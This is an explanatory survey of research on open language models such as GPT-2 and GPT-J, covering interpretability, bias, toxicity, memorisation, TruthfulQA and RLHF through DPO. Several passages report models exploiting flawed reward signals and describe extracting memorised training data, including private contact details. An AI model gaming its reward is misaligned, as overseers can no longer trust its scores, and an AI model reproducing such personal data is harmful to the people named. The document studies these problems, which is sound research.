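The best early test of circuit analysis at scale, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), also used Chinchilla, which is more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small. It examined how the model answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it gets from the text of the right answer to the letter beside it. The existing tools worked on this larger model with little change and identified a small set of heads and MLPs. Some of the heads seemed to represent a position in a list, such as "third item", but this accounted for only part of what they did when the researchers replaced the usual letters with random labels. The explanation was therefore incomplete, as it had been in GPT-2 small.

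Researchers have also found the name task useful for studying newer open models. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compared three sizes of GPT-2 with LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. In all six, changing a limited set of internal directions made the model choose the wrong name. Removing the smallest such set at the repeated name reduced GPT-2 small's accuracy almost to chance, but the other five models still did fairly well until a second removal at the end of the sentence. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) searched automatically for the name circuit in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. Wang and colleagues had needed a long series of manual experiments to find the circuit.

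In an early test of the tuned lens on a chat assistant, Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it unchanged to Vicuna 13B, an assistant built from that model. On conversations, it did about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. The obstacles to using these lenses have mostly been engineering ones. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing tools usually run on a single graphics card, which in practice limits them to models below about 10 billion parameters.

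ROME transferred easily from GPT-2 XL to GPT-J, where its overall score was slightly higher. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) adapted it to Mamba, a type of language model that is not a transformer. CCS also worked on Chinchilla when nobody had planted a distraction, so its central weakness was not due to model size.

### What people still use GPT-2 for

Researchers were still using GPT-2 in 2025 and 2026, when far stronger open models were available, largely because they knew it so well. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) examines why models seem to repair themselves when someone disables a part, as with the backup name movers. Its main experiments used models about a hundred times larger than GPT-2 small, which served as an independent check. Other people had already worked out what each head in GPT-2 small's name circuit does, so nobody could suspect the researchers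 of assigning roles to suit their theory. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same model and task because success is easy to score and the results can be compared with earlier work. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether circuits account for a model's errors as well as its successes, using the 640 mistakes that GPT-2 small made on 60,000 name sentences.

Limited resources are another reason. Because of them, *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, ran its main experiments on GPT-2 XL and tried only one editing method, ROME, on Llama-2-7B.

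The name circuit is the best-understood example in the field, but it is a poor test of whether AI agents can do interpretability, because an agent that "discovers" it may only be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 described the circuit's main groups of heads but credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

### Who did the work

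University researchers did all of the original work on ROME (at MIT, Northeastern and the Technion) and on CCS. One individual introduced the logit lens in an anonymous post. Bau Lab, the research group of one of ROME's authors, credits the post in its teaching material as the first attempt to interpret the internal workings of a GPT-like model. The name circuit and the tuned lens were mainly nonprofit projects. Six of the tuned lens paper's eight authors listed EleutherAI as an affiliation, and three listed a university. The groups overlapped, as Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley co-wrote the papers on the name circuit, CCS and the tuned lens.

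Alignment funding also reached universities. Three of ROME's four authors had an AI alignment grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy, along with money from the US defence research agency DARPA and others. Burns held an Open Philanthropy fellowship. So at least one major funder regarded a university study of GPT-2 as alignment research before LLaMA existed.

GPT-2 was the main subject of three of the four original studies. ROME used GPT-J as a second, larger test model, and CCS used it as one of six models. Both studies would probably have gone ahead with their other models if GPT-J had not existed. Hase and colleagues relied on GPT-J more heavily, but they got the same result when they repeated their main test on GPT-2 XL. OPT and BLOOM appear only as cases where the logit lens failed.

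## What did researchers learn about toxic, false and memorised output?

Researchers can learn a lot about a model by running it many times and reading its output, without the access to its internals that interpretability requires. Between 2019 and 2022, they did this with GPT-2 and EleutherAI's models to study stereotypes, abuse, leaked personal details and popular falsehoods. Two of the main studies also tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which helps show what downloadable weights added.

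### Stereotypes

*The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether language models write less favourably about some groups of people than others. All four researchers worked at the University of Southern California or the University of California, Los Angeles. They used two public models, GPT-2 small and an older Google model called LM_1B. They wrote ten sentence openings, five about work ("XYZ worked as") and five about reputation ("XYZ was known for"). They replaced XYZ with a reference to a woman, a man, or a Black, White, gay or straight person, and had the models continue the text.

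The emotional tone of a sentence is an unreliable guide to prejudice. Two popular programs for scoring tone rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. A sentence about someone known for kindness who died alone is sad, yet it reflects well on the person. Sheng and colleagues therefore defined "regard" as how well or badly a sentence makes readers think of the group it mentions. Three people labelled 360 outputs for tone and regard, without seeing which group each sentence was about. The two sets of labels correlated more strongly for sentences about reputation (0.95) than for sentences about work (0.70).

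The researchers then trained a classifier on some of these labels and used it to score 500 outputs for each group and type of opening. GPT-2 wrote more negatively about Black people than White people, and more negatively about gay people than straight people, with both types of opening. It was more negative about women when the subject was work and about men when the subject was reputation. The word "prostitute" came up often in the outputs about women's work. Google's model showed smaller differences overall. These are rough measurements, because the classifier was right a little under 80% of the time on a test set of only 30 sentences.

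### Toxic language

A year later, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI measured how readily models produce abusive text, including from harmless prompts (*RealToxicityPrompts*, 2020). They took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and gave the first half to GPT-1, GPT-2 small, GPT-3 and CTRL, a model that can imitate different kinds of source. They scored the results with Perspective API, an automated moderation tool that estimates how likely a comment is to be toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion.

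A model can continue the same prompt in many ways, so Gehman and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each prompt and kept the highest toxicity score. The average of these highest scores across all prompts is the expected maximum toxicity. Suppose a model writes three continuations for each of two prompts, and they score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for the first prompt and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for the second. The highest scores are 0.7 and 0.3, so the expected maximum toxicity is 0.5, while the average of all six scores is 0.25. A second measure is the share of prompts that produce at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more, which here is one out of two.

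| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, harmless prompts | At least one toxic continuation, harmless prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | At least one toxic continuation, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 60% | 0.78 | 90% |
| GPT-2 small | 0.51 | 48% | 0.75 | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 50% | 0.75 | 87% |
| CTRL, imitating web text | 0.52 | 50% | 0.73 | 85% |
| CTRL, imitating Wikipedia | 0.49 | 44% | 0.71 | 82% |

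GPT-3 has about 1,400 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, but their results were almost the same. Gehman and colleagues saw a similar match when the models ran without prompts, and suggested it was because OpenAI had designed GPT-3's training data to resemble GPT-2's. On this measure, GPT-2 small, which anyone could download, was a good substitute for GPT-3, which outsiders could reach only through OpenAI.

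They also examined GPT-2's training data, which OpenAI had not released. Perspective rated 4.3% of the documents as toxic, about twice the share in an open imitation of the dataset. At least 40,000 documents had been shared on The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had restricted access to. Access to the weights then let the researchers try to make GPT-2 less toxic. Further training on non-toxic text reduced the share of harmless prompts with a toxic continuation from 48% to 23%, and a slow method that steers the model with gradients reduced it to 17%.

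All these figures depend on Perspective. Gehman and colleagues acknowledged that such tools overestimate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities or uses African American English. Perspective agreed with the researchers' own judgements on 80% of 100 GPT-2 outputs. Google still used the same prompts and scorer on a much larger model of its own in *GLaM* (2021). A review of the tool's use in research, *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), found 61 papers that had used it to evaluate language models. The service will close after 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Later studies will need another scorer, so their results will be hard to compare with the old ones.

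### Memorised text

GPT-2 learned from web pages, some of which contain names, addresses and phone numbers. Many researchers had assumed that a model trained on so much text would not store individual pages. GPT-2 predicted its training text only slightly better than unseen text, and such a small gap usually suggests little memorisation.

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-2 could reproduce passages from its training data. The twelve researchers came from Google, Apple, OpenAI and four American universities. They generated 600,000 passages with GPT-2 XL and selected 1,800 to which the model gave an unusually high probability compared with some other measure, such as the probability given by a smaller GPT-2. Of these, 604 contained text copied word for word from the training data. Most of it was harmless, such as news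 headlines and software licences, but 32 examples included contact details, half of them for private individuals. Some of the copied text appeared on only one web page in the training data.

The researchers chose GPT-2 partly because its training text was already on the public web, so the study would expose little that was secret. They searched for each candidate passage online, but needed OpenAI to compare the candidates with the original dataset. These checks established that GPT-2 had memorised at least 604 passages, but gave little idea of how much it had memorised in total.

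Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, set out to measure the total. They worked at Google, with two also affiliated to the University of Pennsylvania or Cornell. They studied the GPT-Neo models, from 125 million parameters up to the 6 billion of GPT-J, which they counted as part of the family. By their definition, a passage s is extractable with k tokens of context if two conditions hold:

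1. The training data contains some k-token text p followed directly by s.
2. The model continues p with exactly s when it always picks the most likely next token.

In practice they took passages from the Pile, the models' training data, gave a model everything except the last 50 tokens, and checked whether it reproduced those 50 exactly. Fifty tokens is about 25 words in this dataset. They found three regular patterns:

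- **Size.** A tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points.
- **Repetition.** The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the Pile, but often reproduced those that occurred hundreds of times.
- **Prompt length.** GPT-J completed 33% of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after a prompt of 450.

The percentages are high because the researchers chose many repeated passages. In a random sample of the Pile, GPT-J completed 7% of passages after a prompt of about 950 tokens, and the smallest model completed 4%.

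A better model might just be better at guessing predictable text. To rule this out, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 XL completed about 6% of the passages in the main test, while the GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly predictable text, such as number sequences and common phrases. After allowing for such guesses, the researchers estimated that GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of the Pile.

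The weights would have been of little use here without the Pile, which Carlini and colleagues needed to write the prompts, check the answers and count how often each passage occurred. They also tested OPT, whose training data overlapped with the Pile, though Meta had changed it and removed duplicates. The largest OPT model they could obtain, with 66 billion parameters, reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. Without OPT's actual training data, they could not tell whether Meta's careful preparation of the data had prevented memorisation or OPT had memorised other text.

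Because the training data was public, researchers could also automate the check for memorised text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) generated a huge amount of text with the 6-billion-parameter model, matched it against the training set, and recovered more than 30 million different 50-token passages.

### Popular falsehoods

A language model may give a false answer because people often write that answer on the web. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) called these errors imitative falsehoods and predicted that they would become more common as models got better at imitating text. Better training should fix other mistakes, such as GPT-3's answer of "14812" to 1241 × 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). Lin and Evans were at the University of Oxford, and Hilton was at OpenAI.

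Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people would answer wrongly. One asks what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 model answered that you can't see anything, and the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. They tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, along with three families of downloadable models: GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-J (counted as one family), and UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions. They judged the answers themselves. "No comment" counted as true because it asserts nothing false, so they also recorded whether each answer was informative.

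| Model | Parameters | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 43.6% | 54.3% | 10.3% |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 37.9% | 74.5% | 16.2% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 40.0% | 78.9% | 21.9% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 26.8% | 90.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-2 small | 117 million, by Lin and colleagues' count | 35.4% | 68.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 29.3% | 89.8% | 20.8% |
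| GPT-3, smallest | 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3, largest | 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

A person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of a sample of the questions. The study's best-known result is that the largest model in each family in the table gave the fewest true answers. The last two columns suggest that this happened mainly because larger models gave more informative answers, while small models often avoided false statements by saying nothing useful. Among informative answers, about a fifth were true for both the smallest GPT-Neo and GPT-J, and for both the smallest and largest GPT-3.

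Still, greater size did strikingly little to make those answers more accurate. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in a question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better in every family. Lin and colleagues had tested many of their draft questions on GPT-3 and dropped the ones it reliably got right, so GPT-3 was bound to do badly. The open models GPT-Neo and GPT-J helped to answer this objection, because the researchers had not used them to select questions and their accuracy also fell with size.

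#### What happened to the result

The 2021 finding that truthfulness declined with size was accurate for the models of its time, but it did not hold for larger models in general. Lin and colleagues later added results from other developers for Anthropic's model, DeepMind's Gopher and OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. On multiple-choice questions, the largest versions of all three improved slowly with size, although Anthropic's model still showed the decline when its developers left out a built-in prompt that encouraged honesty. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, published by the benchmark's creators in January 2025, reported that the best scores often came from the most capable models and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance. Even base models seemed to improve with size, although the creators were unsure whether this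 held for written answers.

The multiple-choice questions had a separate problem, which was that the answer options often gave away the right answer. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could choose correctly 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. Several wrong options were often rewordings of one another, so the odd one out was a good guess. TruthfulQA's creators responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. A September 2026 audit, *Judging by the cover*, found clues in that version too. True answers begin with a negation 25% of the time, compared with 6% for false ones, and a simple classifier using six such features scored 68.9% without seeing the questions. After the auditors removed the worst pairs, 476 of 790 remained, and the ranking of models stayed much the same.

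These criticisms barely weaken the original finding, which rested mainly on human judgments of written answers. They matter more for the many later studies that used the multiple-choice scores. *Safetywashing* (2024) raised the broader concern that many safety benchmarks largely track general capability, which lets developers present ordinary progress as progress on safety. TruthfulQA's creators accepted part of this in 2025, saying that a good score requires both background knowledge and a "truthful orientation". Once every developer had trained that orientation into its models, they said, most of the remaining differences in scores would come from background knowledge.

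### Would API access have been enough?

Researchers could have done most of this work through an API, without downloading a model. Gehman and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both tested GPT-3 through the API, using academic access granted by OpenAI. Lin and colleagues also used it to train a GPT-3 model to judge answers automatically. Carlini and colleagues designed their 2020 method for someone who could see only a model's text and probabilities. Sheng and colleagues needed only the model's text, but OpenAI had no public API in 2019, so they depended on the download.

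Two of the studies needed more than API access. Gehman and colleagues could not have retrained GPT-2 or steered it with gradients through an API that returned only text. The 2022 memorisation study could have used an API, but only if the model's owner had also published the training data, which OpenAI had not done for GPT-3. EleutherAI's training data, the Pile, was public, and this mattered at least as much to that study as the open weights. For the other studies, the main advantage of open weights was that researchers did not need a company's permission to look for faults in its model, and the model could not change while they worked.

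### Are these alignment failures?

All of these studies are alignment research in the broad sense, but it is less clear whether any qualifies in the narrow sense, which concerns controlling more capable future systems.

Lin and colleagues argued that imitative falsehoods are a case of misalignment, because the training objective rewards imitating web text while users want the truth. They said the same of offensive language. A trustworthy system would have to avoid both, and a failure that grows as models improve is a bad sign for future systems.

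The opposing argument rests on the definition of alignment. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined it as the problem of building systems that are "trying to do what their designer wants them to do". OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict web text, not to be truthful or polite, and web text contains superstitions and slurs. On this view, a base model that repeats them is doing what it was trained to do, and the fault lies with anyone who uses it for something else. The argument is even stronger for memorisation. Carlini and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that memorising the training text is the ideal solution to the training task, so a model that recites someone's address has succeeded at its only task.

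## Could academics train these models on human preferences?

Most of the studies of toxicity, memorised text and falsehoods measured a model's behaviour, whereas preference training changes it and helped turn base models into assistants such as ChatGPT. Few researchers outside the big labs tried training models on human judgements before the end of 2022. But since about 2020 outsiders had been practising the reinforcement learning half of RLHF on GPT-2, using automatic scores in place of people. Beren Millidge's claim that RLHF experiments were almost entirely the preserve of the big labs until LLaMA is therefore roughly right about training on human judgements, but it leaves out this work with automatic scores.

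### How RLHF works

OpenAI itself used GPT-2 for one of the early experiments. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, worked with the 774-million-parameter version, a size that OpenAI had released the month before. Their procedure had three steps:

1. The model writes four continuations of a prompt, and a person picks the best one.
2. A reward model learns to predict those choices. It starts as a copy of the language model, with a new last layer that produces a single number.
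3. The language model writes many more outputs, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts its weights so that the reward model's scores go up.

Most later versions add a stage at the start, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good examples of the task. They also usually ask people to compare two outputs instead of four. For a prompt x and outputs y₁ and y₂, the standard assumption is that

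P(a person prefers y₁) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r is the reward model's score. If the two outputs score 1.5 and 0.5, the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring one is σ(1), or 73%. Training adjusts r to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

A reward model is only reliable for text like the text it has seen. If the language model drifts too far from its starting point, it can find nonsense that happens to score well. RLHF therefore penalises drift. If π is the model in training and π_ref is the starting model, the aim is to find the π that maximises

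E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and the model's own outputs, KL measures how much the two models' predictions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In practice the program gives each output the adjusted score

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Suppose an output has a reward of 2, and the model in training is 148 times as likely to write it as the starting model. The natural logarithm of 148 is about 5, so with β at 0.1 the adjusted score is 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.5.

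Ziegler and colleagues first trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. After training on about 5,000 human comparisons per style, people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's at least 86% of the time. For the cheerful style, they also trained a version on scores from a sentiment classifier, a program that judges whether a text is positive or negative. People preferred the model trained on human comparisons to this version 77% of the time, so the classifier was a poor substitute for human judgments.

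Summarisation needed 60,000 comparisons, and the models learned to copy whole sentences and skip irrelevant openings. The hired labellers liked these summaries better than ones written by people, but no better than the first three sentences of the article. Ziegler and colleagues had told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some labellers seem to have used copying as a quick check for accuracy. When choosing among four summaries, the researchers agreed with the labellers only 46% of the time and with each other about 60% of the time. An experiment with an automatic score could not have uncovered this problem, because it came from how people judged the summaries.

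OpenAI published code for the method and some of the human labels. The code ran only on the smallest GPT-2 and did not include the version of the method that keeps collecting new human judgements during training. Labellers had preferred that version's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time.

### Automatic scores in place of people

The code soon had a successor outside OpenAI, *TRL* (von Werra, Belkada and colleagues, 2020), a library that largely follows the structure of Ziegler and colleagues' PPO procedure and works with the open models that the company Hugging Face distributes. In its first example, GPT-2 received a few words of a film review and had to finish the review positively. The reward came from a sentiment classifier built on Google's BERT, and training took about two hours on one graphics card, according to Weights & Biases' *An Example of Transformer Reinforcement Learning*.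 Anyone with a good workstation could therefore practise the optimisation step without human judgements.

In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington used automatic scores to try to make GPT-2 large less toxic. Their method has the model write continuations, scores them with Perspective API, and sorts them into five groups from worst to best. It then puts a marker for the group in front of each text, trains the model on all of them by ordinary word prediction with a penalty for drifting from the original model, and repeats the cycle. To get clean text from the trained model, the user starts the prompt with the best group's marker.

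Lu and colleagues measured toxicity the same way Gehman and colleagues had. Lu and colleagues' own method reduced the share of harmless prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 52.0% to 3.5%. PPO, which they ran for comparison, reduced it to 4.4% but made the text somewhat less fluent.

Perspective API supplied both the reward and these figures, so the model might have learned to exploit the API's errors. Lu and colleagues therefore also asked people to compare the texts. The raters judged Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's 21% of the time, and GPT-2's less toxic 7% of the time. When they compared Quark with PPO, they picked each 12% of the time. The human ratings therefore supported the improvement over GPT-2, but not the slight advantage over PPO that Quark had in the automatic scores.

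*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, October 2022) introduced a larger library, RL4LMs, and seven tasks for comparing training methods. The team included researchers from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, the Allen Institute and the University of Washington. They used GPT-2 small to continue film reviews and T5-base, a Google model with 220 million parameters, for the other six tasks, which included summarising news and translating into German. The main experiments used automatic rewards, such as a sentiment classifier's score or a measure of how many words the output shared with a reference text.

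These experiments showed how the drift penalty affects training. On film reviews, PPO with the penalty raised the average sentiment score from 0.49 to 0.60. Removing the penalty raised the score to 0.84 but made the text much less natural. Its perplexity, a measure of how surprising another language model finds it, rose from 33.8 to 41.9. On two other tasks, the penalty did harm when the starting model was bad at the task, because it kept the output close to that model's nonsense. Supervised fine-tuning before PPO solved this.

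Ramamurthy and colleagues also had people rate outputs from five of the tasks. The ratings mostly matched the automatic scores. However, the scores favoured models trained with supervised fine-tuning plus PPO over those trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, and the raters disagreed with that ranking on two of the five tasks. The researchers suspected that PPO had found ways to raise the scores that only human readers could detect.

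By the end of 2022, university researchers had the tools to study how optimisation works, how to keep it stable and how models exploit a flawed reward. All three matter to alignment, even in the narrow sense, because a more capable future system might exploit a flawed reward more effectively. GPT-2 was sufficient for this work, but human feedback was still missing.

### Human comparisons before LLaMA

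Some researchers outside OpenAI had also worked with human feedback. Ziegler and colleagues cited earlier experiments that used people's judgements as rewards in translation and dialogue, one of them from 2018, before GPT-2 existed. They also cited another group's concurrent study of summarisation. However, this work provides little evidence of what GPT-2 and its successors made possible.

RL4LMs included one complete run of RLHF, on the task of writing a sensible sentence that used a given set of words. Ramamurthy and colleagues showed each of 417 pairs of sentences to three crowdworkers, trained a reward model on the majority choices, and then used its scores to train T5-base. In a new round of comparisons, people preferred the resulting model in 682 cases (54%) and a model trained on an automatic score in 587 (46%), a small but statistically reliable gain from a very small amount of data.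 The reward model was the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, so the experiment did not use GPT-2, GPT-J, OPT or BLOOM.

CarperAI, EleutherAI's RLHF lab, built a library called trlX for larger models and used it on GPT-J to repeat OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts. Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx*, dated late December 2022, gives the first account of this. A longer one, Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, followed on 10 January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT and a month before LLaMA.

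CarperAI took GPT-J through every stage of RLHF. It first fine-tuned the model to imitate 116,722 summaries written by Reddit users, then trained a copy as the reward model on 92,858 comparisons that OpenAI had hired labellers to make and had then published. Finally, it used PPO to train the fine-tuned model to score higher on the reward model. The reward rose during training, while the summaries came to share fewer words with the human-written ones. OpenAI had seen the same fall in its own study and regarded word overlap as a bad guide to what people like. CarperAI's account left readers to compare sample summaries, so it showed that the pipeline ran on GPT-J but not how much people preferred the results.

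#### Where the preference data came from

CarperAI did not need to hire anyone because OpenAI's comparisons were free to download, but those comparisons covered only summaries. In 2022 Anthropic published a dataset much closer to an assistant's work, with about 170,000 conversations between a person and an AI. Each conversation ends with two replies and a label marking the one the person preferred. Anthropic kept the language models that generated the replies private, so outsiders could train on the judgements but could not run the models themselves.

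Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *trlX*, later used human judges to test models trained on both datasets. The group came from CarperAI, Georgia Tech, EleutherAI and elsewhere. They trained models from EleutherAI's Pythia family and GPT-NeoX-20B, with GPT-J as the reward model. At 6 and 20 billion parameters, people preferred the PPO model's summaries to those of a model with only supervised fine-tuning more than 70% of the time. On the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, people preferred the PPO model in at least 60% of comparisons at every size, down to 160 million parameters. Some of the training prompts came from text-davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model.

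Academics could also study whether using RLHF to make a model more helpful lowers its scores on standard tests, which was disputed. OpenAI had found some loss, known as the alignment tax, while Anthropic had reported small gains in large models. Havrilla and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss. When they skipped that stage and applied PPO directly, the models lost far less, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model improved slightly. Smaller models could not learn from the reward without supervised fine-tuning first, so this experiment needed a model about the size of GPT-J.

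The trlX paper appeared in December 2023, well after LLaMA, and its library also supported LLaMA, but its main experiments used EleutherAI's models. The paper used OPT only to compare training speeds and did not use BLOOM.

#### Why so few tried

In October 2022, Ramamurthy and colleagues wrote that missing benchmarks and code were holding the field back, and pointed out that OpenAI had not published the data behind InstructGPT. Havrilla and colleagues said that the need for training software and datasets had limited academic study of RLHF. They also mentioned the memory use of PPO, which keeps several copies of a model loaded at once. Neither group complained that the open base models were too weak. Both groups built libraries, so they could be expected to stress the lack of them, but their account fits the order of events. The first full run on GPT-J came within months of the release of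 Anthropic's data and of software that could handle models of that size.

Getting the code to work was harder than the three-step outline suggests. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) says outsiders had trouble reproducing OpenAI's results because many small choices can upset training, outputs such as long programs are hard to judge, and experiments are slow. Ramamurthy and colleagues had already found that one such choice, using dropout, often made reinforcement learning fail completely. Dropout is a routine technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Havrilla and colleagues needed large batches of text and had to stop training early, before the model began to exploit the reward model.

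The cost of labels was probably a smaller obstacle, at least for simple tasks. Ramamurthy and colleagues paid crowdworkers at least $15 an hour. If each of Ziegler and colleagues' style comparisons took a minute, 5,000 would cost about $1,250 at that rate. The 60,000 comparisons of summaries would have cost more than twelve times as much, because each took longer to read.

However, CarperAI already had GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, and its plans suggest it thought better models were needed as well. It announced that it would train and release a large instruction-following model with EleutherAI, Hugging Face, the labelling company Scale AI and others. The Decoder's *CarperAI wants to bring a more secure open source alternative to GPT-3* reported that CarperAI called an open release "crucial for enabling academics" and others to build on state-of-the-art models.

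### Preferences from the start of training

RLHF corrects a model after it has learned from the web. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked whether it would be better to use human preferences from the start of training. They published the paper in February 2023, the month LLaMA was released. Most of them worked at the University of Sussex, New York University or Northeastern University, and others worked at Anthropic or the nonprofit FAR AI.

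"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" used the design of GPT-2 small to train new models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens, a small fraction of what a large model is trained on. The training text came from the Pile for two of the three tasks, avoiding offensive text and avoiding personal details, and from public code on GitHub for the third, writing tidy Python code.

The most successful method was conditional training. A program scored every sentence or line of the training text and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model then learned to predict the text as usual, including the markers. To generate new text, the researchers started with the "good" marker and let the model continue. This let the model learn from the bad text without imitating it, whereas deleting that text would have left it with less to learn from.

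The average toxicity score of the model's output fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011. The model did about as well as an ordinary one on standard tests, and prompts designed to provoke offensive text were less effective on it. Korbak and colleagues also tried the usual order, with ordinary training first and a shorter stage with the markers afterwards, but this removed much less of the toxicity. They argued that learning good behaviour from the start is easier than unlearning bad behaviour, and cited evidence that larger models forget their training data less readily. If so, the advantage might grow with model size, but this could not be tested with models of 124 million parameters.

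Despite the title, a toxicity classifier, a detector of personal information and a program that checks Python style scored all the training text, and no person judged any of it. Korbak and colleagues trained their models from scratch, using GPT-2's published design and public training data, so the study depended less on open weights than it may seem. They also used samples from GPT-3, through OpenAI's API, to check that their models had not lost general ability. LLaMA could hardly have helped with this kind of pretraining research, since it was released already trained.

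### Direct preference optimisation

In May 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), from a group at Stanford, introduced DPO, a way to train on human comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO therefore avoids PPO, whose fragility and expense had kept outsiders away from RLHF.

#### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF, a high reward minus a penalty for drift. For any given reward r, the model that achieves the best balance has a known formula:

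π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula raises or lowers the starting model's probability for each output according to that output's reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It resembles Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior belief. Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley argued for that interpretation in a 2022 paper, which Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), lists among its contributions.

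The formula is useless for direct calculation, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible output. But it can be turned round to express the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

People's choices depend only on the difference between two rewards. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms are identical and cancel when one reward is subtracted from the other. With y_w for the preferred output and y_l for the rejected one, the loss for a single comparison is

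L = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The training program only needs the probabilities that the two models give to the two outputs, which it can compute directly. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this shortcut does not restrict which preferences the method can represent.

Suppose β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowered that of the other answer by 1. The model is now about 7.4 times as likely to write the preferred answer as it was before training, and about 0.37 times as likely to write the other. The margin inside σ is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.574, the loss is about 0.55. The loss was 0.69 before training, when both probability ratios were 1 and their logarithms were zero.

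Each comparison's effect on the weights is proportional to σ(−margin), which is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.43 in this example. A pair that the model ranks the wrong way round has a negative margin and so counts for more. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method without this weighting, the model could start producing meaningless text.

#### The experiments

All the models in the main experiments came from OpenAI or EleutherAI.

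| Task | Model | Who or what chose between the training outputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a film review positively | GPT-2 large | A sentiment classifier | Better sentiment scores than PPO for the same amount of drift |
| Summarise a Reddit post | GPT-J | OpenAI's labellers | Beat human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO |
| Reply to a user | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | People in Anthropic's dataset | The only inexpensive method to improve on the replies that people had preferred |

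GPT-4 judged the summaries and replies. To check its judgments, Rafailov and colleagues asked people to compare DPO's summaries with PPO's, and they chose DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with a human judge on 67% of these comparisons, about as often as two human judges agreed with each other (65%). But its verdicts depended on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt didn't ask for concise summaries, GPT-4 favoured longer ones and chose DPO's only 47% of the time.

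DPO also outperformed PPO when Rafailov and colleagues tested the Reddit summarisers on news articles. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's. Both figures are low, but the models had never trained on news.

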